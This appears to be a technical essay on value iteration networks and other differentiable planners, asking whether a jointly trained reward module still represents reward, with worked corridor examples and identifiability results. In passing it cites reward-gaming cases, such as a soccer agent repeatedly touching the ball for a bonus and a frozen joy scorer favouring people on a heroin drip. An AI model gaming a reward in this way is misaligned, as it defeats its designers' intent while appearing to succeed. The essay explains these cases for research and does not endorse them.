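# Differentiable planners trained end-to-end around a reward module

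## What is a planner with a reward module, and what would it mean for the module to keep its meaning?

A differentiable planner chooses actions by computing their consequences in advance, using operations that gradients can pass through. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can therefore also train the planner's inputs and parameters. Such planners usually contain a reward module, whose output the planner uses as reward (or, with the sign reversed, as cost), and a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers the best-known examples and related systems, including value iteration networks (2016), TreeQN (2018), and MuZero (2019), which reached the top level in chess, Go and shogi with a learned model. Many of these systems train every part at once on a shared set of losses. Engineers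 named one part "reward" when they designed the system, and the question is whether its output still represents reward after training.

### Value iteration in a corridor

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy.

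Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a small example. Three cells, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, are stacked from top to bottom, with an exit above $s_1$ and another below $s_3$. The agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and entering either exit ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

Value iteration finds the best achievable value of every state by repeating one formula:

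$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \overline{V}_{\text{old}}(s,a) \big)$$

Here $\overline{V}_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the average of the previous round's values over the states that action $a$ may lead to, each weighted by its transition probability. Each application is a Bellman update: immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state, taken for the best action. Starting from zero everywhere, three updates give these values:

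| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One update | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two updates | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three updates | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After one update, only $s_3$ has a nonzero value, because it is the only cell where a single move earns the reward. The next update gives $s_2$ a value of 0.9 × 1, and the one after that gives $s_1$ a value of 0.9 × 0.9. A fourth update changes nothing. The best policy is to move down from every cell, and an agent can find it by comparing the two moves in each cell. In general, as Murphy notes, every update shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$.

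### How gradients reach the reward module

Tamar, Wu and colleagues observed in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) that on a grid, this formula needs only operations that image-recognition networks already contain. A convolution, a weighted sum over neighboring cells, adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, with one output channel per action. Taking the maximum over the channels then picks the best action. Stacking these two operations $K$ times performs $K$ rounds of value iteration. Sums and products have simple derivatives, and the maximum passes the gradient to the action with the highest value. Backpropagation, which computes how much each number in a network contributed to an error, can therefore run from the chosen action back through all $K$ rounds to the rewards.

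The corridor shows what arrives there. Suppose the reward module starts with exactly the right numbers, one for entering each cell or exit. Writing $r$ for its outputs, the value of moving down from $s_1$ is

$$Q(s_1,\text{down}) = r(s_2) + 0.9\, r(s_3) + 0.81\, r(\text{bottom}) = 0.81,$$

and the value of moving up is $r(\text{top}) = 0$. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "down" a probability of 0.69. Now train on one demonstration in which an expert at $s_1$ moved down, with the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action. The agent already prefers the right move, but the loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so the gradient is not zero. One gradient step of size 1 adds 0.31 to the reward for entering $s_2$, 0.28 for $s_3$ and 0.25 for the bottom exit, and subtracts 0.31 for the top exit. The module held the true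 reward, and a single correct demonstration moved it away. The largest increase even went to $s_2$, where the task pays nothing.

If the loss instead uses the discounted return the agent collected as its target (0.81 from $s_1$), the correct rewards produce no error, so training leaves them unchanged. The same is true of any other rewards with the same discounted sum along the path.

The gradient depends on which states the plan visits. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which introduces a method for learning from recorded data, proves that the gradient of a policy's value with respect to a learned model of transitions and rewards is a discounted average over the states the policy visits inside that model. States outside the plan get no weight, so training can leave errors in their reward uncorrected.

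Some researchers use this route deliberately. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to infer what people want from how they act. It uses a value iteration network to model how a person plans, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward by backpropagation until the planned behavior matches the person's.

### Where the reward comes from

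Designers can fill the reward module in three ways, and much of the confusion about such systems comes from assuming that what is true of one way is true of another.

Designers can write the reward by hand. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model, a learned transition model trained to predict next states. The user picks the task only when the system runs, and the planner finds actions by following gradients through the model. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a prominent advocate of planning with world models, has proposed a fuller version. In his design, described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that training cannot alter sits beside a trainable critic that predicts future cost. Gradients flow through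 the fixed cost to the other modules without changing it, so a reward can be differentiable without being trainable.

A system can also learn the reward separately and plan with it afterwards. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) describes the traditional method, which fits the reward and transition models to data by maximum likelihood. Under common assumptions, this means minimizing the squared difference between prediction and observation. Because the reward model is fitted only to the data, it receives no gradient from the planner's failures. The paper instead proposes training the model to improve the performance of the resulting policy.

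Joint training links the components most closely, because gradients from shared losses adjust the reward module, the transition model, the value function and the encoder (the part that turns observations into the network's internal state) together. In a value iteration network, the loss may depend only on actions, but joint training can also use observed rewards. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), on robot control, gives an algorithm that updates the encoder, dynamics, reward model and critics in one step. It uses the losses of an earlier method, TD-MPC, one of which compares predicted with observed reward. Both designs count as joint training, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

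### What the label promises

A labelled module appears to offer an objective that people can read. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) argues that someone who cannot understand the objective a system has learned can hardly tell whether its behavior will match what people want.

The other attraction of a reward module is that people could edit it to change the agent's goal. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that if the objective is separate from the model of the environment, the same model can serve many tasks without relearning the dynamics. LeCun (2026), in the lecture *World Models*, goes further and describes agents as controllable and safe if they search for actions that meet a stated task objective, subject to "guardrail" objectives for safety. Alignment researchers have wanted something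 similar for agents that have no labelled objective. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested finding the search process inside a trained AI and pointing it at a chosen target. *Searching for Goals* reports an attempt on a small game-playing agent. The investigators concluded that they could redirect some of its goal-dependent reflexes, at least partly, but they found no long-range planning that they could redirect. With a reward module, designers know in advance where to make the change.

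But naming a module in a diagram does not constrain what it learns during training, as other fields have also found. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) examined networks built from modules that are each named after a reasoning step. The modules' intermediate outputs differed from what the names implied. Extra supervision on the modules made them much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy.

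Concept bottleneck models are an even closer parallel. These networks first predict human-chosen concepts, such as bone spurs, and then predict a final answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares training the two stages independently, one after the other, or jointly with a weight that balances concept accuracy against accuracy on the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tests models with a single concept in the layer. The jointly trained model predicted the answer better than a correct value of the concept would allow, so the layer was carrying other information. Models trained in separate stages did about as well as one given the true concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that joint training often gives the best accuracy, but that the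 concepts can drift from their intended meanings. A planner restricts its reward input more tightly than an ordinary predictor restricts a concept layer, because the Bellman update fixes how rewards combine. The parallel therefore makes drift in reward modules plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

### Three things called reward

The word "reward" refers to at least three quantities in this literature. The intended reward expresses what the designer wants. The reward signal is the number the agent receives during training. The module's output is the number the planner uses.

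The reward signal can differ from the intended reward when the designer rewards the wrong behavior. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. (One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.) Freezing the module does not correct a badly chosen reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument against LeCun's hard-wired cost in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun wants the cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift", but Byrnes replies that nobody yet knows what the cost should be. For instance, a frozen classifier that scores human joy might give its highest scores to people kept on a heroin drip.

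The gap between the signal and the module's output has a different cause, because training itself can create it. When Tamar and colleagues trained their network by reinforcement learning, the signal was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. The design didn't require the module to output those numbers, and they write that the rewards the planner uses are "not necessarily the true rewards". In the main grid-world experiments, the network learned by imitating optimal paths, so it received no reward signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) raises the broader question of what objective a learned system will have if it is itself an optimizer. A reward module seems to make that objective directly visible, provided the module's output really is the objective.

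### Three tests of meaning

"True reward" will from here on mean the reward function of the task, the one that generates the signal. A module keeps its meaning to the extent that it passes three tests:

- Prediction: its output matches the true reward, on states outside the training data as well as on those within it.
- Transfer: another planner, or a new policy trained on the output, behaves well as measured by the true reward.
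- Editing: changing the output changes the agent's behavior as the same change in the task's real reward would.

Transfer failures are well documented for learned rewards outside differentiable planners. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that some rewards learned from human preferences could not train a new policy from scratch. Evaluating only the policy trained alongside the reward misses this defect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that repaired rewards mostly still worked when policies were retrained with new random seeds, though in a glucose-monitoring task performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the repair had taken. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) reports a success with a differentiable planner, where training through the planner produced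 internal representations that researchers could reuse to specify rewards for other tasks.

The tests can disagree, and the corridor supplies a case for each pair.

A reward module can predict accurately on recorded data and still transfer badly to a new planner. For example, a module that is right about every move in the recorded runs, but outputs 5 for the top exit, which no run entered, sends a new planner up instead of down. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) documents a real case, in which a learned reward closely matched the true one on its training transitions but would have drawn the agent to an object that destroys the goal in a changed environment. A module can also transfer well when its predictions are wrong. If it outputs ten times the true reward for every move, any planner that maximizes reward acts exactly as it would with the true rewards.

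A module can predict the true reward correctly even when editing its output doesn't change what the agent does. This happens if the agent's final layers ignore the plan. If we move the 1 from the bottom exit to the top, the agent still walks down. The general design of Tamar and colleagues allows this, because the network that picks the action receives the observation directly as well as the planner's values.

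A module can support editing but fail to transfer when two errors cancel. Suppose the real reward is at the bottom exit, but the module puts the 1 at the top exit and the agent's transition model has "up" and "down" exchanged. The agent plans a route to the top, and its moves take it to the bottom, where the reward is. If the module's outputs for the two exits are exchanged, the agent walks to the top, as it should if the task's rewards had changed places. But a planner with correct transitions, given the original module, goes the wrong way from the first step. The result of editing also depends on which edit is made. An editor who tried to move the goal to the top exit by writing a 1 there would see no change in behavior, because the module's output there is already 1.

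## How do value iteration networks work, and what do their reward maps contain?

In the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues, the reward module outputs one number for every cell of a map, so researchers can plot its output and compare it with the maze. They have published only a few such plots. Those of the original design show the same basic pattern, and later attempts to improve the network help explain what causes part of it.

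### From a map to a move

In the main experiment, the agent must reach a goal on a square grid with randomly placed obstacles. It receives its own position and an image with two channels, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal. The network computes a move in six steps.

1. **Reward map.** A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid $\bar R$ with one number per cell. It has two layers of 3 × 3 filters, so the number for a cell can depend on anything up to two cells away.
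2. **Convolution as transition.** For each internal action $a$, the network takes a weighted sum over the cell $s$ and its eight neighbors, with $\delta$ running over the nine offsets:
$$\bar Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta} \big( W^R_{a,\delta}\, \bar R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\, \bar V(s+\delta) \big)$$
3. **Maximum.** The new value of the cell is the largest of these sums, $\bar V(s) = \max_a \bar Q_a(s)$.
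4. **Repetition.** Starting from $\bar V = 0$, the network repeats the convolution and the maximum $K$ times with the same weights. Tamar and colleagues set $K$ to 10, 20 and 36 for grids 8, 16 and 28 cells wide, so that information about the goal could reach every cell.
5. **Selection.** The network keeps only the numbers $\bar Q_a(s)$ for the cell where the agent stands and discards the rest of the grid.
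6. **Final layer.** A layer with its own weights turns those numbers into probabilities for the eight possible moves, using a softmax.

Some weights make the network perform exact value iteration. If $W^R$ holds the probability of each displacement and $W^V$ holds the same probabilities multiplied by the discount factor, the loop performs true Bellman updates. But training can produce weights that aren't probabilities, and the two kernels don't have to agree. The internal actions don't have to match real ones either, since the network has ten of them for eight real moves, and the final layer translates between them.

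The training data consisted of 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each. The loss compared only moves, so it had no reward term.

### How well the networks plan

Tamar and colleagues tested the network on new maps and counted a run as successful if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They compared it with a plain convolutional network and with a fully convolutional one, a design normally used to label every pixel of an image.

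| Grid | Value iteration network | Plain convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grid, the fully convolutional network predicted single moves slightly better than the value iteration network did (an error of 0.09 against 0.11), yet it failed far more often over whole paths. The paper's explanation is that the value iteration network makes its mistakes on less important parts of the path. Success also fell when each of the $K$ rounds had its own weights instead of repeating the same update, from 99.3% to 95.6% on the 16 × 16 grid, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data.

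A harder test used overhead photographs of Mars, each covering a 16 × 16 grid. A cell counted as an obstacle if the ground in it sloped by 10 degrees or more. The network received the photograph but no elevation data, and it learned only from shortest paths. It succeeded on 84.8% of new runs. An ordinary shortest-path planner succeeded on 90.3% when it used the output of a classifier trained on the same photographs with the true obstacle labels.

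Joint training therefore came within six points of the success rate of a system whose intermediate output anyone can check against the slopes. That is impressive for a network that had to learn about obstacles from paths alone. But the success rate doesn't show whether the reward map separated steep cells from flat ones. A map could miss a steep cell far from any sensible route, or penalize flat ground beside a cliff, with little effect on the success rate.

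### What the plots show

Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned reward map for a sample grid world. The reward was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal, and a slightly negative constant everywhere else. The resulting values peaked at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles, and they concluded that the network had learned a useful planning computation.

The pattern looks remarkably like a reward function that a person might write. In fact it has the same signs as the reward signal in the authors' separate reinforcement learning experiments, although the network in the plot had never received a reward. (The signs were not forced, since reversing both $\bar R$ and the kernel $W^R$ leaves every output unchanged.)

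In *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018), Lee, Parisotto and colleagues also trained a value iteration network on mazes and plotted its reward map. The map had the same large positive number at the goal and large negative numbers on the walls. They describe the negative numbers as a workaround.

The network works around a limitation of its own transition model. The kernels $W^R$ and $W^V$ are the same for every cell and every map, so they can represent that moving north takes you one cell north, but not that a wall blocks the move. Obstacles affect transitions in the real task, but the network can record them only in its reward map. Tamar and colleagues remark in a footnote that the network still planned successful paths "by appropriately shaping the reward". This is an example of their more general warning that the planner's rewards need not be the true ones.

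The wall penalty that the workaround requires depends on how long the detours are. Suppose that entering an open cell gives a reward of -0.01, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and a wall one cell thick stands between the agent and the goal. Going straight through the wall gives a total reward of $1 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty on the wall cell. A detour of $n$ moves gives $1 - 0.01(n-1)$. The planner takes the detour only if $c$ is larger than $0.01(n-1)$, which is 0.1 for a detour of 11 moves and 1 for a detour of 101.

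This affects the three tests of meaning differently. The prediction test can't be applied at walls, because the task defines no reward for positions the agent can't occupy. The reward map could still pass the transfer test, because a planner given the wall locations would never use the penalties and would find the goal using the rest of the map. The map fails the editing test because changing the reward for entering a wall would make no difference in the real task, but setting the penalty to zero in the network would send the agent into the wall.

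Tamar and colleagues also deliberately built versions whose reward input holds something else. In a hierarchical version, one planner works on a coarser copy of the map, and its values enter the detailed planner's reward layer as an extra channel. They call this learned reward shaping, and it raised success on the 28 × 28 grid from 97% to 98.1%. Anyone who interpreted that layer as reward would be mistaking another planner's values for it. In a task where the agent follows links through an encyclopedia to find a page that matches a query, a page's reward is a learned measure of its similarity to the query, so pages that merely resemble the target can also receive reward.

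### One wall, two places to store it

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) found in *Value Propagation Networks* that wall penalties can fail on larger maps. Their first design, VProp, gives every cell a propagation number $p$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much value can pass through it. The network should give walls a $p$ close to 0, but it can instead leave $p$ high and give them a negative reward. Both solutions work equally well on maps of a fixed size, but on larger maps the penalty is too small to outweigh the longer detours.

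Their second design, MVProp, removes the choice. Its update is

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max\Big( V_{\text{old}}(s),\ \max_{s'} \big[\, p(s)\, V_{\text{old}}(s') + (1 - p(s))\, r(s) \,\big] \Big),$$

where $s'$ runs over the neighboring cells. Only positive rewards spread through this formula, so the only way to mark a wall is to block propagation. After reinforcement learning, MVProp reached the goal on every 64 × 64 test map, against 53.2% for VProp and 4.0% for a value iteration network. The gap to VProp is persuasive evidence that storing walls in the reward was doing harm, although VProp's results also varied widely between training runs.

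MVProp's reward map still doesn't match the reward signal. The environment gave a reward of −1 for walking into a wall and a small negative reward for each move, and a module limited to positive rewards can't output either. The successful design gave the module a clearer role, which was to mark where it is good to be.

### Separating "forbidden" from "unrewarding"

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, measured how often the wall penalties fail. They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states, at least one move into a wall scored at least as high as a permitted move. The agent also got stuck. In one plotted example, it stayed where it was because the cell below it had a higher value than the surrounding cells, although the route to the target led elsewhere.

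These mazes are harder than the original grids. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, observes that value iteration networks are less robust where paths branch heavily, as in a maze, than on maps with scattered obstacles. The high success rates of 2016 are therefore compatible with the failures in 2021. A penalty that is enough to route a path around an isolated obstacle may not stop value from spreading through a thin wall with a long corridor behind it.

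Ishida and Henriques list four ways in which the network departs from true value iteration:

- The maximum includes moves that are impossible in the current cell.
- The reward belongs to a cell, whatever move leads into it, so the network cannot penalize a single transition.
- Rewards and values pass through separate kernels, so neither kernel has to represent the physical movement of the agent.
- Transitions are the same everywhere, which leaves obstacles to the reward map.

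Their own planner, CALVIN, adds a learned number $\hat A(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for whether action $a$ is available in state $s$. A motion model $\hat P$ gives the probability of each displacement. For every action except "done", which ends the task, the update is

$$Q(s,a) = \big(1-\hat A(s,a)\big)\,\hat R_F + \hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s\,|\,a)\,\big[\hat R(a, s'-s) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The constant $\hat R_F$ is the reward for attempting a forbidden move. When $\hat A$ is 0, only the first term remains, and the move is worth $\hat R_F$ however high the value on the other side of the wall, so the reward map no longer has to contain walls. In the same check of permitted against forbidden moves, the failure rate fell from 24.6% to 1.6%. On fully visible mazes, CALVIN reached the target in 99.0% of runs, compared with 75.6% for the value iteration network, whose results varied greatly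 with the random seed.

The new formula was not enough by itself. Ishida and Henriques also added two losses, one that trains the availability scores to match the expert's choices and another that trains the motion model to match the displacements in the demonstrations. They added no such loss for the reward. In mazes that the agent could see only in part, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of runs with both losses, 84.1% without the availability loss and 8.3% without the motion loss. An ordinary value iteration network would use the same demonstrations, so the gain came from using them to train the two components for their specific jobs.

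In mazes that the agent had to explore, CALVIN's reward map was low on cells the agent had already seen and high on unexplored ones. Once the target came into view, the map instead had a single peak around it. Ishida and Henriques describe CALVIN's rewards and values as fully interpretable, but write that the value iteration network's reward map "does not offer a direct interpretation".

A person can make sense of the CALVIN map, but it gives high values to unexplored cells even though the task rewards only finding the target. These values could be an exploration bonus, which the planner needs because value iteration over positions can't compute the value of new information. They could also be a forecast of where the target is, since the paper's plots for agents that turn as well as move show the reward for choosing "done" in each cell, and an unexplored cell might be the target. A forecast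 should shrink as the number of unexplored cells grows, because each becomes less likely to hold the target, while a bonus need not. The plots alone don't show which reading is correct.

CALVIN's advantage over older designs also narrowed on real images. Using indoor photographs taken by a robot, CALVIN found its target object in 70.3% of runs in training environments, compared with 61.6% for the value iteration network. In new environments, the figures were 47.6% and 45.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

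### Does the planner need to look like value iteration?

If the reward map holds walls and exploration bonuses, the resemblance to value iteration might be only a convenience. Lee and colleagues tested how much it contributes by taking it away. They pointed out that the network in its usual form is already a recurrent network, in which every cell holds one number and updates it from its neighbors, with the maximum as an unusual nonlinearity. Their Gated Path Planning Network replaces that update with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit whose learned gates control how much of the old state to keep:

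$$h_k(s),\, c_k(s) = \text{LSTM}\Big( \sum_{\delta} W_\delta\, h_{k-1}(s+\delta),\ c_{k-1}(s) \Big)$$

Here $h$ is a vector of hidden numbers in each cell and $c$ is the unit's memory. Information still spreads from cell to neighboring cell, but the update no longer adds a reward to a discounted value or takes a maximum over actions. In the paper's experiments, feeding the "reward" map in again at every round helped little, so it entered only at the start, and no quantity in the network has the role of reward after that.

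On 15 × 15 mazes with moves in four directions, this network found optimal paths from 99.2% of states, against 93.9% for the value iteration network. The gap grew when Lee and colleagues cut the training set from 25,000 mazes to 10,000 (97.8% against 90.3%), although they had expected the value iteration form to help most when data was scarce. The new network also learned faster and depended less on the random seed. They concluded that the built-in assumptions of value iteration "are not necessary" for a good path planner, but allowed that the older network might simply be hard to optimize.

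They tried to separate those explanations with a third design, Hyper-VIN, which predicts a different transition kernel for every cell. It could in principle represent true value iteration, walls included, so a well-trained version should have matched the exact algorithm. Gradient descent didn't find that solution. The trained networks found optimal paths from only 75.1% of states on average, with large differences between runs, while 20 rounds of exact value iteration found them from 94.2%.

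The same comparison had a more surprising result on mazes where the agent can only drive forward or turn by 90 degrees. Exact value iteration with 20 rounds found optimal paths from 85.1% of states, while a trained value iteration network with the same number of rounds found them from 97.8%. A network running exact value iteration on the true rewards and transitions would also have scored 85.1%, so this one was computing something else. One possible reason for its higher score is that the exact algorithm uses a round for every turn, while the network's grid has no orientations and can pass information one cell further each round. Lee and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the network's weights and reward vectors did not find a reason why it did so well on these mazes. This result is the clearest sign in the early work that a value iteration network can plan well even if its components don't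 do what their names suggest.

The case for gated networks over value iteration networks is weaker on long paths. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested both on 25 × 25 mazes whose shortest paths took 130 to 230 moves. The gated network succeeded in under 3% of these runs at every depth they report. An ordinary value iteration network succeeded in about 8% with 60 layers and in none with 150, because very deep networks are hard to train. Their version kept the value iteration update and added connections that carry values past many layers, random exploratory actions during training, and a filter that discards any exploratory value lower than the ordinary update would give. With 300 layers, it succeeded in 90% of the runs. They suggest that the gated network, which has less planning built in, may be better suited to learning patterns for short tasks.

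CALVIN, which follows value iteration more closely than the original value iteration network does, also did better than the gated network on fully visible mazes (99.0% against 91.3%). The structure of value iteration seems useful when designers implement it faithfully and can train it, but networks can solve short mazes without it. A high success rate is therefore no evidence about the reward map, since a network that doesn't use reward in its updates can also achieve one.

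### Deeper networks and a simpler reward map

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, went much further with depth and also repaired the transition model. Their network reads the maze and predicts a separate kernel for each cell, as Hyper-VIN did:

$$\bar V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \sum_{\delta} \bar T_{s,a,\delta}\, \big( \bar R(s+\delta) + \bar V_{\text{old}}(s+\delta) \big)$$

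A softmax turns each kernel into proper probabilities. Its purpose is to stop gradients from exploding, and training failed on every task without it. It also means that rewards and values pass through the same transitions, which the original design did not require. Another change applies the loss directly to intermediate layers. For a maze whose shortest path takes $l$ moves, training also scores the moves the network would choose after $l$ or more rounds, which gives the early layers a usable gradient.

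On 100 × 100 mazes with shortest paths of 1,200 to 1,800 moves, the 5,000-layer network succeeded in 88.7% of runs, while the original value iteration network, the gated network and the highway network all scored zero. Restoring the old fixed kernel sharply reduced performance on 35 × 35 mazes, so letting transitions depend on the walls was an important part of the improvement. This is consistent with what CALVIN and MVProp had shown on smaller maps.

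Research on these deeper networks has focused on success rates and path lengths. The closest thing to an inspection of the reward map is a plot in the highway network paper, where Wang and colleagues compare learned values and find that their network's values stay higher far from the goal. The plot doesn't show whether the reward map penalizes walls, because a sensible value map can result with or without such penalties.

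The reward map of the 5,000-layer network would be unusually easy to check. In the maze experiments, its reward module is a single 1 × 1 convolution, so the reward for a cell depends only on what is in that cell. Each cell is open, a wall or the goal, so the whole map reduces to three numbers. The planner doesn't need a wall penalty now that its transition kernels can represent walls, but the training loss doesn't remove one either. Reading the three numbers would show whether the penalty disappears anyway.

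## Can training on behavior tell reward, transitions and value apart?

Many value iteration networks learn only from an expert's moves, so the training loss measures only the planner's choices, not its internal reward, transitions or values. Two older fields have studied what can be inferred from such choices. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behavior. A branch of econometrics does the same for people, usually to predict how they would respond to an untried tax or price. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and ask whether a policy is enough to recover the discount factor, reward function and transition model that together determine it. Without further restrictions, these three components can't be recovered from the policy alone.

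In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The reward function has 40 and the transition model has 360, so behavior supplies 30 equations for 400 unknowns. Several different sets of components therefore fit the training signal equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. In a differentiable planner, this problem has several sources, and each makes the reward module harder to interpret in a different way.

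### Potential-based shaping

When an agent chooses by softmax, its action probabilities reveal only the differences between the values of its actions:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Adding the same number to every $Q$ in a state therefore changes nothing that an observer could see. Potential-based shaping does exactly this. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, which is zero once the episode has ended, and replace the reward by

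$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. Over a whole plan only the first term remains, so $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and the policy stays the same.

In the corridor from the first section, the only reward was 1 for entering the bottom exit. If $\Phi$ is the true value of each cell (0.81, 0.9 and 1), shaping turns the rewards into these:

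| | Down | Up |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | −0.81 |
| $s_2$ | 0 | −0.171 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | −0.19 |

The agent behaves exactly as before, but reaching the goal now gives no reward. Every state has a value of zero, so the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one, and the planner doesn't need to look ahead. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can explain any softmax policy this way, since setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability gives a perfect fit.

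A shaped module fails the prediction test. Whether it passes the transfer test depends on whether the transitions stay the same. Suppose we swap the corridor's two controls. A planner with the true reward for entering the bottom exit presses "up" and gets there. A planner with the table above presses "down" whatever the controls do, so it leaves by the top, because the table has the old transitions built into it. A module that also sees the next state can avoid this by outputting $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for the state actually reached. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies under any transitions, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

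The result of the editing test depends on whether the edit adds to an entry or overwrites it. Adding a number to a shaped reward has the same effect on behavior as adding it to the true one, because the shaping terms still cancel, but this is not true of overwriting. For example, if an editor tries to delete the goal by writing a 0 for moving down from $s_3$, nothing changes, because the table already has a 0 there, and the agent still walks to the bottom. Subtracting 1 from the same entry makes the agent indifferent between the two directions in every cell, as it should be in a corridor without rewards.

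Cao and colleagues proved exactly how much freedom remains when the transitions and the discount factor are known. For a softmax policy $\pi$ with temperature $\lambda$ (the setting that controls how random the choices are), planning with the matching "soft" version of value iteration, take any function $v$ at all. Exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

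This leaves one free number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state spaces and adds that rewards in situations the policy never reaches are also free. An agent that always takes its single best action reveals even less, because its choices show which action it ranks highest, but not by how much.

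A value iteration network's reward map has only one number per cell, which rules out most shaping but not always all of it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that rewards that depend only on the state are identifiable up to a constant unless some non-constant potential produces a change that also depends only on the state. Such a potential exists on a grid colored like a chessboard if the agent must always move one cell north, south, east or west, because it then alternates between black and white squares. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every white one cancels over each pair of steps, so the agent's choices don't change. Diagonal moves break this alternation, and the agent in the original experiments of Tamar and colleagues could make them.

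### The sign and scale of a reward map

The sign reversal that the original value iteration network allows is part of a wider freedom. The planner uses only the product of the reward map $\bar R$ and the kernel $W^R$, and for any positive $c$,

$$W^R \bar R = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{c}\, W^R\Big)\big(-c\,\bar R\big).$$

A map with high numbers at the goal and low numbers on the walls therefore has an equally good counterpart with low numbers at the goal and high numbers on the walls. The usual penalty on large weights would favor some sizes of $c$ but neither sign, since the penalty is the same for a weight and its negative. The sign depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

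This reversal is harmless to anyone who inspects the kernel along with the map, but it matters for edits, because raising the number in a cell of a reversed map drives the agent away from that cell. Later designs such as CALVIN and the 5,000-layer network send rewards and values through the same transition probabilities, which can't be negative, so the reversal can't occur.

### Exchanging reward for transitions

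Shaping leaves the transition model alone. If training adjusts that too, the reward can absorb its errors. The planner computes the value of an action as $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$, or $r + \gamma P v$ for short. Replace $P$ by any other transition model $P'$ and ask which reward $r'$ leaves the result unchanged:

$$r' + \gamma P' v = r + \gamma P v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r' = r + \gamma\,(P - P')\,v$$

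Such a reward exists for every $P'$, however wrong. If $v$ is the optimal value function of the true model, it also satisfies the Bellman equation of the false model, so the match holds however many updates the planner makes. A loss that compared both actions and values would not distinguish the two models either.

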